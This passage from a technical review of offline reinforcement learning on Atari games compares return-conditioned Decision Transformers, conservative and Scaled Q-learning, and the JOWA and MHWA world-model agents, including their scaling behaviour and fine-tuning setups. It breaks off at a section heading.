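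Lee and colleagues also cut off the least likely returns and actions before sampling. The exact formula doesn't seem to matter much, since drawing 128 returns from the model and keeping the highest worked about as well. Their design also keeps old targets in the window. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that feeding a model the whole history of targets hurts performance, and that the current one is enough.

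### Results on 41 games

The recordings come from DQN agents that each learned a single game. Lee and colleagues chose 46 games in which DQN does much better than random play, trained on 41 of them and kept five for fine-tuning. For each training game they used two DQN runs of 50 million steps each, unfiltered and including the poor play from early in training. The full dataset has 4.1 billion steps, or almost 160 billion tokens.

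The models had 10, 40 and 200 million parameters. The largest took eight days to train on 64 of Google's TPU chips. Its batch size and number of updates imply about 20 passes through the recordings. It reached an interquartile mean of 126% of the human level, compared with 101% for the recordings. Specialists trained on one game each did better.

Lee and colleagues compared the model with a cloning version of the same transformer, which has no return token, and with a DQN variant that learned all 41 games by playing them. These are some of the raw scores:

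| Game | Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Cloning | DQN variant, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 290.6 | 185.6 | 32.6 |
| Asterix | 14,706.3 | 5,162.5 | 2,949.1 |
| Crazy Climber | 126,018.8 | 123,350.0 | 146,362.5 |
| Amidar | 101.5 | 101.0 | 629.8 |
| Bank Heist | 5.0 | 63.1 | 1,069.6 |
| Video Pinball | 1,007.7 | 1,140.8 | 85,351.0 |

The model's performance varies widely between games. Its human-normalized score is about 1,000% in Breakout and 6% in Amidar. Lee and colleagues report that it outperforms behavioral cloning in 31 of 41 games. In their full list of raw scores, it is ahead in 35, though sometimes by as little as half a point, as in Amidar. The DQN variant, which came second overall among the multi-game agents, scores higher than the model in 13 games.

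The comparison omits a strong competitor. Four years earlier, the agents of Hessel and colleagues, which rescaled each game's returns, had reached a median of 110.7% over 57 games. The 40-million-parameter Decision Transformer has a median of 79% over its 41 games. The sets of games differ, and the older agents could play as they learned, so these scores don't settle which method is better. But they weaken the case that training transformers on recordings is the best way to get one network to play many games.

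Larger models scored higher across the range of sizes that Lee and colleagues tested. They trained the largest model only once because of the cost, so its score could be due to luck. They trained the 40-million-parameter model five times, and its interquartile mean averaged 95% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest model scored 31 points higher, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance unless large models vary much more between runs.

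In Lee and colleagues' experiments, conservative Q-learning, which learns from recordings by estimating returns as DQN does, did not improve with model size. A later system of this type, Scaled Q-learning, did outperform the Multi-Game Decision Transformer on recordings of poor play. To test whether the transformer itself explained the good results, Lee and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, the usual choice for Atari, with the same return-conditioned objective. It scored lower than the transformer but higher than conservative Q-learning with the same type of network, so both the architecture and the training objective seem to contribute.

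Return conditioning was meant to let an agent outperform the players it learns from. Lee and colleagues tested this by comparing the model's three best episodes in each game with the best score anywhere in the recordings. The model scored much higher in a number of games. This is a demanding test because the recordings contain 100 million steps per game, while the model played only 16 episodes. The model can therefore sometimes beat its data, but its three best episodes don't measure its average performance.

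### Whether the bad play helps

Lee and colleagues tested whether beginners' games are worth training on when the agent is only asked for expert play. Using the 40-million-parameter model, they kept only the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns in each game. This filter improved behavioral cloning but made the Decision Transformer worse. The Decision Transformer trained on all the data also beat cloning trained on the filtered data.

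They had expected this for two reasons. Bad play is more varied than good play, so it shows the model more of each game and of what happens after a mistake. Any cutoff between expert and non-expert play is also arbitrary, while return labels preserve differences in quality. The analysis by Brandfonbrener and colleagues also supports this expectation. Cloning only the best tenth of the episodes uses a tenth of the examples, while return conditioning can learn from all of them, provided the weaker episodes contain useful information about how to act.

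However, the filter reduces the amount of data as well as improving its quality. The expert-only model may have done worse because it had a tenth as many episodes, not because those episodes were all good. A mixed set of the same size would have separated the two effects, but Lee and colleagues don't report one. The result is still useful in practice, because someone with recordings of mixed quality can train on all of them. This matters most for a new game, which may not have an expert agent yet.

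### Mistaking luck for skill

In a game of chance, what a player did before a high return is not necessarily a good way to get one, but return conditioning assumes that it is. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a choice between two actions. One gives 100 points with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, and the other always gives 10. In every recording with a return of 100, the player took the gamble, so an agent asked for 100 will always gamble and will average 1 point instead of 10.

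Expert action inference leads to the same mistake. If half of the recorded players gambled, a return of 100 has a probability of 0.005 and a return of 10 has a probability of 0.5. But the 90 extra points add 7.5 to the log-weight of the higher return, which makes it 18 times as likely as the lower one. The agent then gambles about 95% of the time, unless the cutoff for unlikely returns removes the return of 100.

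A more modest target doesn't necessarily help. In an example by Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, the recorded player picks at random among three actions. One always pays 1. Another also pays 1 half the time, but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Of all the recordings that earned exactly 1, a third took this gamble. An agent asked for 1 copies them and averages

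$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

although a return of 1 was available for certain. The calculation already assumes unlimited data, so more recordings won't fix it. Paster and colleagues confirmed this in a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. Going from 5% of the data to all 5 million frames did not improve the return-conditioned agent.

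Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound on how far the agent can fall short of its target, for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\text{target} - \text{average return} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest probability that a step differs from what a deterministic rule predicts, $\alpha$ is the share of recorded episodes that achieved the target, and $H$ is the number of steps. If nothing is random, $\epsilon$ is zero and the agent achieves the target. But even a little randomness can make the guarantee useless. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 steps, the bound is 120, which is more than the maximum possible score of 100 points.

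Atari games hide this weakness because they are nearly deterministic. Lee and colleagues also tested without sticky actions to reduce variation between episodes. The scores on the 41 games are therefore weak evidence of how the method would handle tasks with more chance, such as driving or playing against an unpredictable opponent.

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, sorts the trajectories into clusters and replaces each trajectory's recorded return with the average for its cluster. One network assigns the clusters, and a second tries to predict the environment's next state using the cluster as an input. The first network is trained so that knowing the cluster doesn't improve this prediction, which makes the clusters reflect the player's actions rather than chance. In the three-action example, this relabels the gamble from 1 to about −2.5, and an agent asked for 1 takes the safe action.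 In the game 2048, the best success rate rose from 57% with ordinary return conditioning to 81%, compared with 70% for conservative Q-learning. However, the method needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that its training can be sensitive to the settings.

Yang and colleagues object that an average return can still group together two very different ways of playing that earn the same amount, and that ESPER doesn't handle random rewards. Their method replaces the return label with a learned code $z$ for each trajectory, constrained to carry no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action already give. To act, the agent samples many codes, estimates the average return of each, and follows the one with the highest estimate. *ACT* (2023) uses a simpler signal, the advantage, which measures how much better an action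 is on average than the alternatives in the same situation. All three methods replace the return of a single episode with an estimate of what happens on average.

### Joining pieces of different games

A second objection applies even when nothing is random. Suppose one player always starts at A, sometimes walks to a crossroads, and always turns the wrong way there, earning 0. Another starts at B, walks to the same crossroads and turns the right way, earning 1. Their routes together show that the best way to play from A is to follow the first player to the crossroads and then turn as the second does. Combining parts of different routes like this is called stitching.

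Using a slightly more formal version of this example, Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning can't learn to earn a return of 1 from A. No recording that starts at A earns 1, so the data doesn't show what to do there for that return. Reading the history makes matters worse. Every recording that reaches the crossroads from A takes the wrong turn, so a Decision Transformer has no example of the right turn after that history, even though the right turn appears elsewhere in the data. Methods that estimate values avoid this problem because they learn that the crossroads is worth 1 and pass that value back to the step before it, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

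Neural networks generalise, so they might have stitched the pieces together anyway. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on a simulated point that had to move around a wall to a goal, using recordings that covered only parts of the route. A simple return-conditioned network that sees only the current position did almost as well as the value-based methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely, because it kept following the recorded trajectories that began as its own had. When the researchers added recordings that led away from the goal, the simple network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by copying the most common first move, and the target return had contributed nothing.

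The Multi-Game Decision Transformer takes only four frames as input, so this effect of history may be weaker than in a model with a long window. That would help explain why it beats the best recorded score in some games, but no experiment on the model tests stitching directly.

Even in a deterministic task, good episodes can be too rare in the recordings to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task in which the better of two branches gives more reward per step, but the recorded player takes the rewarded action there only 10% of the time. Moderate returns then come mostly from the worse branch, and only very high returns indicate the better one. With 20-step episodes, fewer than one recording in ten billion has such a return. A value-based method only needs to have seen each step, even if no single episode contains them all.

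On standard robot-control data, value-based methods also beat return conditioning on most of the datasets that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried, most clearly in mazes that require stitching together parts of different recorded paths. The Decision Transformer did best with 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand manipulating a pen, which were good but covered few situations. With 5,000 expert demonstrations, the value-based methods caught up. Return conditioning is therefore a reasonable choice for Atari recordings that include strong play, but less so when good play appears only in fragments.

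*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists several attempts to add stitching, including intermediate targets and windows of adjustable length. Another attempt replaces recorded returns with values from Q-learning. In the crossroads example, this would raise the label on the first player's walk to the crossroads from 0 to 1, so a request for 1 at A would match a recorded move. However, this method brings back the value estimates that the Decision Transformer was designed to avoid.

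## Learning values and predicting frames instead of imitating

The Decision Transformer avoids value estimates, but an agent needs them to combine the good parts of poorly played games. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, learns these values directly. Early attempts to apply it to many games at once had poor results. Later agents fixed this, and the most recent ones use a transformer that both estimates values and predicts the next frames.

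### How Q-learning can beat its data

The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the next situation. For each recorded step, the training program computes the right-hand side from the network's current estimates and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the result. The gap between the two sides is the temporal-difference error.

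In the crossroads example, the right turn gets a value of 1 from the recording of the player from B. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the step from A to the crossroads then gets a value of $0 + 0.99 \cdot 1 = 0.99$. An agent that follows these values therefore earns a point starting from A, which no recorded player did.

The maximum in the equation also causes the main difficulty. Suppose that on some Breakout screen the recorded players moved left or stood still, but never moved right. The network still outputs a value for moving right, but that value is a guess. If the guess is too high, the maximum selects it and the error spreads to earlier steps. An agent that can play the game would try moving right and correct its estimate. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that an agent that learns only from recordings never gets this correction.

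### The conservative loss, term by term

Their remedy, conservative Q-learning, adds a penalty to the usual error. For a recorded action $a$ in situation $s$, the loss is

$$\alpha\left(\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q_\theta(s,a') \;-\; Q_\theta(s,a)\right) + \text{TD error}$$

The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, so minimising it lowers the highest values, where overestimates do the most harm. The term $-Q_\theta(s,a)$ raises the value of the action the player took. The TD error comes from ordinary Q-learning and keeps the values tied to the rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

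Suppose there are two possible actions, a recorded one with a value of 2 and an untried one with a value of 5. The penalty before multiplying by $\alpha$ is $\log(e^2 + e^5) - 2 = 3.05$. If the untried action's value falls to 1, the penalty drops to 0.31.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that pushing values down, without also raising the values of recorded actions, makes every estimate a lower bound on the true value if $\alpha$ is large enough. But the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this tends to make the estimates far too low. Adding the term that raises the values of recorded actions gives a tighter bound, which holds for the policy's average value in each situation but not for every action. The more data there is, the smaller $\alpha$ can be.

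The penalty is also a behaviour cloning loss, because it equals $-\log$ of the probability that a softmax over the Q-values gives to the recorded action. Conservative Q-learning therefore combines imitation with learning from rewards, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight.

### Why larger value networks did worse

Lee and colleagues tried conservative Q-learning on their 41 games with networks of about 5 to 120 million parameters. The larger networks played no better, and Q-learning variants without the conservative penalty did even worse. Lee and colleagues blamed temporal-difference learning, which becomes less stable in larger networks.

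Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*, instead blamed the network. Lee and colleagues had used IMPALA, a convolutional design common in Atari research. Its scores also fell with size under return conditioning, which involves no temporal-difference learning. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues' own agent, Scaled Q-learning, improves with size and makes three main changes:

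- **ResNets.** These are deep convolutional networks from image recognition, here with up to 101 layers in the main experiments. The researchers also replaced the usual averaging over the image with learned weights for each position. That detail alone raised the interquartile mean on 40 games from 68.9% to 114.1%.
- **A categorical return distribution.** For each action, the network outputs probabilities for 51 possible returns, evenly spaced from −20 to 20, and trains them with cross-entropy, the loss used for predicting tokens. The Q-value is the average of this distribution, so equal probabilities for 8 and 12 give a Q-value of 10.
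- **Normalised features.** The network divides the vector it computes from each screen by its length, so that every vector has length 1. On six games, this raised the largest network's median score from 80.4% to 98.0%.

The categorical distribution replaces a squared-error loss, which produces larger updates for games with larger values. With the largest network, the median score on 40 games was 59.5% with squared error and 98.9% with cross-entropy, even though the squared-error version already rescaled the rewards. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues don't know whether the gain comes from modelling the whole distribution or from treating the problem as classification. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) reports that cross-entropy also helped value networks scale in other domains.

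However, the categorical loss can't explain why Scaled Q-learning succeeded where Lee and colleagues failed, because they used it too. The difference must come from something else, such as the network, the normalised features or the weight on the penalty. Lee and colleagues set that weight to 1, 20 times the 0.05 used by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, which pushed the earlier agent harder towards imitation. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues took the IMPALA scores from the earlier paper, so their comparison of networks doesn't separate the effect of the network from that of the penalty, though they say their own preliminary tests agreed with those scores.

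Removing the penalty altogether hurt performance much more on 40 games than on six. The interquartile mean fell from 114.1% to 13.5% on 40 games and from 223.4% to 188.3% on six.

### When the choice of objective matters

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues trained on two sets of recordings from the same 40 games. One contains only the first fifth of each DQN run, when the agents still played poorly. The other contains whole runs. The scores are interquartile means on the human scale:

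| Recordings | Level of the recordings | Decision Transformer, 200 million parameters | Scaled Q-learning, 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth of each run | 51% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| Whole runs | 93.5% | 111.8% | 114.1% |

The researchers trained each large model only once. Lee and colleagues' smaller Decision Transformer varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, so Q-learning's 2.3-point lead on whole runs is no evidence that it is better there. Its 47-point lead on early play is far too large for that kind of variation to explain.

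The two agents also differ in their networks, so the objective may not explain the whole gap. Behaviour cloning with the same network and the same early recordings is a cleaner comparison. Scaled Q-learning has a higher raw score than cloning in 31 of the 40 games. In Demon Attack, it scores 14,230 points and cloning scores 766. In Breakout, however, cloning scores 275, compared with 351 for Scaled Q-learning and 39 for the Decision Transformer, so most of the gap between the two agents in that game has little to do with learning values. Scaled Q-learning also fails badly in some games, such as Time Pilot, where it scores 767 points and random play scores 3,568.

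The early recordings are also fewer, which could have hurt the Decision Transformer more, but a later experiment makes this less likely. In *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of agent on a random tenth of the recordings from 15 games, which keeps the mix of good and bad play. The Decision Transformer scored 49.8% and Scaled Q-learning 42.0%. Their version of Scaled Q-learning was a reimplementation trained for 1.75 million steps instead of the original 10 million, so it may not have reached its full strength. Still, the result is no evidence that having less data favours Q-learning when the recordings include expert play.

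Learning values therefore seems to matter most when the recordings contain little good play to copy. This agrees with *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022), which found that offline reinforcement learning has the advantage when data is noisy or rewards are sparse. It also showed that, on long tasks, offline reinforcement learning can do better with mediocre data, if it is noisy enough, than cloning does with expert data.

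Scaled Q-learning is an alternative to the sequence models. It uses a convolutional network that takes the last four frames as input and has a separate output layer for each game, so it cannot choose actions in an unseen game until someone adds and trains a new output layer.

Transformers can also learn values, but they have their own scaling problems. *TQL* (2026) traces poor results in large transformer value networks to attention collapse, where the network attends to only a handful of tokens. Preventing the collapse made larger networks perform better again.

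### JOWA: values and frames in one transformer

Cheng and colleagues combined value learning with a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. Their agent, JOWA (Jointly-Optimized World-Action model), reduces the compute needed to predict screens by compressing each one into 36 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. The transformer reads eight frames and their actions, or 296 tokens, along with a learned label for the game. Separate output layers, shared across all games, predict the next image tokens, the reward, whether the game ends, and the return distribution for each action.

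The loss for the world model is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{world}} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t}\Big(\ln p(r_t) + \ln p(d_t) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\ln p(z_t^k)\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of frames, $K = 36$, $z_t^k$ is image token $k$ of frame $t$, $r_t$ is the sign of the reward, and $d_t$ marks the end of a game. Each probability depends on the preceding tokens and the game's label. The loss for values is conservative Q-learning with the categorical distribution:

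$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} = \alpha\left[\log \sum_a \exp Q(o_t,a) - Q(o_t,a_t)\right] + D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(Z_{\text{target}} \,\|\, Z(o_t,a_t)\right)$$

Here $Z$ is the predicted return distribution and $Z_{\text{target}}$ is the one computed from the reward and the estimates for the next step. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. The joint loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{world}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$$

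with $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$. Cheng and colleagues first train the world model alone for 250,000 steps, then everything except the image tokeniser for another 1.5 million.

When it plays, JOWA uses the world model to check its values by looking two steps ahead. It takes the two to four actions with the highest Q-values, predicts the frame that would follow each, and repeats this from the most promising predictions, a procedure known as beam search. It scores each path by

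$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \gamma^2 \max_a Q(\hat s_2, a)$$

and plays the first action of the best path. Suppose the Q-values in Breakout are 5.2 for moving right and 5.0 for moving left. After moving right, the world model predicts no reward and a screen whose best Q-value is 3.0, so the path scores 2.94. After moving left, it predicts a point on the second step and a best Q-value of 4.5, for a score of 0.99 + 4.41 = 5.40. JOWA moves left, although its Q-values alone favoured moving right. Cheng and colleagues show that planning tightens the bound on the error of the values if the world model's own errors are small enough compared with theirs.

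### What JOWA's score depends on

Using a tenth of the recordings from 15 games, the largest JOWA reached an interquartile mean of 78.9%. The best competitor was Elastic DT, a Decision Transformer with an adjustable history length, at 50.2%. Planning accounts for almost all of this lead:

| Parameters | JOWA without planning | JOWA with planning |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 27.1% | 37.1% |
| 70 million | 45.1% | 47.6% |
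| 150 million | 50.8% | 78.9% |

Without planning, the largest JOWA performs about as well as Elastic DT, so joint training on values and frames didn't by itself produce a better player than return conditioning on this data. It did produce a world model good enough to plan with, but planning slowed play from 10.8 to 1.26 frames per second in a test on seven games.

The size of JOWA's lead over Elastic DT also depends on the summary score. Their medians are 45.6% and 40.0%, a much smaller gap than between their interquartile means. With 15 games, the interquartile mean averages nine scores, and three of them (Carnival, Name This Game and Star Gunner) supply about two thirds of JOWA's total. JOWA beats the human in six of the 15 games.

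Cheng and colleagues tested the parts of the loss with a 40-million-parameter model on six games:

| Version | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|
| Full loss | 112.3% |
| No world-model loss | 65.9% |
| No conservative penalty | 63.7% |
| Extra training on imagined play | 46.4% |
| Value loss doesn't change the transformer | 30.7% |
| Squared error instead of categorical loss | 12.6% |

The poor result with squared error supports the finding of Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, who used a very different network. Cheng and colleagues say the world-model loss helps by stabilising value learning. But an agent without a world model also can't plan, so the drop to 65.9% probably has both causes.

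Training on imagined play made the agent worse, although world models are commonly used this way in single games. Cheng and colleagues suggest that prediction errors build up over several imagined steps, or that their penalty for imagined data was too strict. They didn't test these explanations because the run took 31 days.

### What scale improves, and what it doesn't

JOWA's average score rises with model size, but its scores on some games fall. In Centipede, the smallest model scores 5,669 points and the largest 4,677. Cheng and colleagues report that longer training doesn't help, and they know of no fix.

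Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, studied the effect of size on world models alone. The design is deliberately plain. An image network compresses each frame into one vector, and a transformer predicts the next vector and reward from up to 144 earlier steps. For each of 26 games, Kim recorded 100,000 steps from a trained agent whose actions were mostly random at first and mostly its own by the end. Kim then trained a separate world model for each game at seven depths, from 2 to 96 layers, or about 6 to 300 million parameters. The effect of size on prediction error for held-back recordings depended on the game:

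| Effect of a larger model | Number of games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions get worse | 6 | Breakout, Amidar, Ms. Pac-Man |
| Worse at middle sizes, best at the largest | 2 | Pong, Qbert |
| Predictions keep improving | 12 | Assault, Demon Attack |
| No change beyond a small model | 6 | Freeway, Seaquest |

In the games where larger models performed worse, they predicted their training data almost perfectly, so they were overfitting. Kim suggests that Breakout is hard to learn from so few recordings because a tiny error in the ball's angle soon puts the ball in the wrong place.

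A single model trained on all 26 games didn't have this problem. Once it was large enough to fit its training data, increasing its size further improved or preserved its predictions in every game, up to about 1.2 billion parameters. The improvement may have come from having 26 times as much data in total, rather than from the variety of games. To check, Kim kept the total at 100,000 frames and replaced half of the Amidar data with data from another game. When the other game was Assault, the error on Amidar kept falling up to 48 layers, whereas with Amidar alone it rose sharply between 12 and 24 layers. The effect was much weaker with Gopher. Variety therefore seems to help, but the evidence comes from only two pairs of games.

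In the four games where Kim compared models of equal size, the single-game model still predicted better than the joint one. Kim also evaluated the joint model only on its predictions, not on how well an agent plays using it. The study's agents trained entirely inside world models reached a median of 77% of the level of the agents that supplied the recordings, but they used single-game models, each at the best size for its game. Larger joint world models therefore look promising, but the study doesn't show that they produce better players.

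*MHWA* (2026), published in October, describes an attempt to improve on JOWA by changing the structure of the network instead of its size. Its transformer has two parts:

- A "manager" reads every fourth token and produces a summary of the context, which stays fixed for the next four tokens.
- A "worker" reads every token and makes the predictions. Each of its layers contains four small networks, called experts, and uses two of them per token. The choice depends on the token and the manager's summary.

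The slowly changing summary is meant to limit the build-up of prediction errors, and the experts are meant to let different games use different weights. The summary changes slowly only compared with the tokens, since each frame takes 36 tokens and the manager updates about nine times per frame.

The total loss adds two terms to JOWA's world-model and value losses. One trains the manager to predict the token at the next position it will read, and the other encourages the worker to use all experts equally. The worker's losses don't change the manager's weights, so short-range details can't displace the manager's summary.

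A 77-million-parameter MHWA trained on a tenth of the recordings from 14 games reached an interquartile mean of 88.4%, compared with 52.9% for a 70-million-parameter JOWA trained on the same data. Each result pools three training runs, and the 95% confidence intervals, 74–103% and 46–60%, don't overlap. MHWA also needs 43% less computation per training sequence than this JOWA. The evidence that MHWA outperforms the 150-million-parameter JOWA, which scored 83.3% on these games, is weaker because that figure comes from Cheng and colleagues' published scores, not a new training run.

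The repeated runs also show how much scores in individual games depend on chance. The retrained JOWA almost exactly matched the published average of 53.1% for its size, but it averaged 7,081 points in Demon Attack, where the published model scored 1,409. MHWA's three runs scored 7,800, 24,000 and 25,500 in Star Gunner. It is therefore hard to tell from single runs which games' scores rise or fall with model size.

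Tests of MHWA's parts used a 44-million-parameter version on six games. This version's interquartile mean of 56.4% fell to 21.4% when the manager read every token, and removing either the manager or the experts lowered it to about 45%. The parts seem to help, but this smaller version is not a strong agent. Cheng and colleagues' 40-million-parameter JOWA reached 112.3% on the same six games, though the tests used different releases of the data and may have differed in training length.

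JOWA and MHWA share their output layers across games, which brings them closer to handling a new game than Scaled Q-learning. But both still rely on a learned label for each game, which an unseen game lacks. Both teams therefore fine-tuned their agents on held-out games, where MHWA and the largest JOWA scored about the same.

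## Fine-tuning a pretrained agent on a new Atari game

Researchers have fine-tuned the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, Scaled Q-learning, JOWA and MHWA on new Atari games. The three teams that also trained a network from scratch all found that pretraining helped. The size of the benefit is less clear, because the teams made different choices at almost every step of fine-tuning.

### Choosing the test games

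The researcher first picks the test games and leaves them out of pretraining. Lee and colleagues held out five games that cover different kinds of play, so that the result depends less on any one skill. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man are maze games, Pong involves tracking a ball, and the player shoots vertically in Space Invaders and horizontally in Star Gunner. But some of these games are similar to training games. Pong resembles Breakout, which also has a paddle and ball, and Space Invaders resembles Demon Attack.

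Cheng and colleagues held out Gravitar, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Robotank and Yars' Revenge when training their agent, JOWA. Its 15 training games are nearly all shooting games and include no paddle game, so Pong is further from them than it was from the Multi-Game Decision Transformer's training games. Ideally, researchers would grade in advance how far each held-out game is from the training games. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for Atari, with a near group that includes Alien and Assault and a far group that includes Othello and Klax.

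### Deciding what data the new game supplies

Lee and colleagues used 1% of the DQN recordings of each held-out game, sampled at random with no quality filter. Their paper is inconsistent about how much data this was. The main text gives it as 1 million steps but describes the source as a 50-million-step dataset, 1% of which would be 500,000. The better figure is the appendix's, roughly 500,000 transitions. The 1 million probably comes from counting both of the 50-million-step runs that the researchers used for each training game. At four frames per step and 60 frames per second, 500,000 steps is about nine hours of play.

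Cheng and colleagues used only 5,000 steps per game, or less than six minutes of play, from the last fifth of DQN's training, when it played best. A small expert sample like this is realistic if a good player can record a few games, but mixed data is more realistic if no good player exists yet.

To test the effect of weaker data, Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned JOWA on 5,000 steps sampled from whole DQN runs and, separately, on 5,000 from only the first fifth of those runs. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is DQN, the interquartile mean was 64.7% with expert data, 51.1% with data from whole runs and 38.3% with data from the first fifth. Better data therefore helped a lot on average, but in Gravitar the expert data gave the lowest score of the three.

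The agent can also collect its own data by playing the new game. This requires no recordings, but the agent has to discover for itself what earns points. In *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues briefly tried this with Space Invaders, and it didn't work well with any of their pretrained networks. They suspect the networks hadn't learned how to explore. Recordings avoid this problem because another agent has already done the exploring.

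### Keeping or resetting the output layer

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, JOWA and MHWA use the same output layers for every game, so they can start a new game with everything they learned about choosing actions. JOWA and MHWA have no label for the new game, but they can learn one during fine-tuning, like any other weight.

Scaled Q-learning needs a new output layer for each new game, but Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues replaced every layer after the visual encoder, the part of the network that turns a screen into features. They trained these later layers from random weights. This removes anything the layers had learned that might not suit the new game, but also anything that would have been useful. Cheng and colleagues object that an agent reset this way needs a lot of data and many updates to adapt.

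*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) tests whether keeping a pretrained Q-function helps in simulated robot tasks. Two agents started with the same pretrained policy, but only one also started with a pretrained Q-function. The pretrained Q-function gave no advantage, even after several attempts to make it help. This result doesn't apply directly to Scaled Q-learning or JOWA, which have no separate policy and choose actions by their Q-values. In these agents, resetting the layers that produce the Q-values also resets how the agent plays. None of the four Atari teams compared keeping and resetting these layers in the same agent.

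### Setting the learning rate and the number of updates

A high learning rate can overwrite what the network learned in pretraining before it learns anything useful from the new data. Lee and colleagues lowered the rate from 0.0003 to 0.0001 for fine-tuning. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.0002 to 0.00005, mainly because their fine-tuning batches were 16 times smaller, and smaller batches give noisier updates. JOWA's rate stayed at 0.00005, the value from its second pretraining stage.

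The number of updates means little without the batch size and the amount of data:

| Agent | Updates | Batch size | Samples per recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | 100,000 | 256 | About 50 |
| Scaled Q-learning | 300,000 | 32 | About 20 |
| JOWA | 50,000 | 32 | About 320 |

JOWA is fine-tuned with the fewest updates but reuses its data the most, because it has so little. This makes overfitting more likely, so when to stop matters more. Cheng and colleagues reported the snapshot with the highest score during fine-tuning. Finding that snapshot requires playing the new game repeatedly, which a purely offline procedure wouldn't allow. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues instead reported the score after the last of their 300,000 updates.

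### Running a from-scratch control

Pretraining on other Atari games has often failed to help, so researchers can't assume that it did. *Actor-Mimic* (2015), an early study of multi-game pretraining, reports that it saved up to 5 million frames of training in Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball but slowed learning in Robotank. In *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), ordinary fine-tuning from earlier games helped in only 5 of 12 target games. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) added recordings of similar games to pretraining on the target game, and most scores fell. Gato's pretraining also didn't help in Boxing.

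The control should use the same network, learning method and data as the pretrained agent, but start from random weights. It should also get enough updates to learn the game, since an untrained network may need more of them. Anything else that fine-tuning adds needs its own control. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, describes an agent that continues to train on old games while it learns the new one. Its experiments include one version without pretraining and another without the continued training on old games.

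### The Multi-Game Decision Transformer on five new games

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 200-million-parameter model separately on each of their five held-out games, with the same objective as in pretraining. They compared it with four other ways of pretraining on the 41 training games:

- **Conservative Q-learning** used the same loss for pretraining and fine-tuning.
- **Contrastive predictive coding (CPC)** trains a network to tell the screen that really came next from randomly chosen screens.
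- **BERT**, adapted from language models, hides parts of a 16-step recording and trains a network to match the hidden screens to their context.
- **Attentive contrastive learning (ACL)** adds action prediction to BERT.

CPC, BERT and ACL only produce a network that represents the screen. Lee and colleagues added new layers to it and trained them on the new game by behaviour cloning.

The Decision Transformer performed best overall, and all five pretrained agents outperformed conservative Q-learning trained from scratch on the same 1% of the data. Lee and colleagues show these results only in charts. Larger Decision Transformers did better after fine-tuning, whereas conservative Q-learning scored much worse with larger networks. Since CPC and BERT did worse than the Decision Transformer, Lee and colleagues conclude that learning to represent screens isn't enough for good transfer.

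The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. CPC, BERT and ACL were fine-tuned by cloning unfiltered recordings, so they learned to play like the average of good and bad players. The Decision Transformer learned from the same recordings but aimed for high returns when it played, and it was a much larger network. Either difference could explain its lead, even if all the methods had learned equally useful things from the other games.

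The from-scratch control has a similar weakness. It shows that pretraining helps conservative Q-learning, but without a Decision Transformer trained from scratch, we can't tell how much pretraining helps that model. Lee and colleagues also don't report how many updates the control was trained for.

### Scaled Q-learning on new games and new variants

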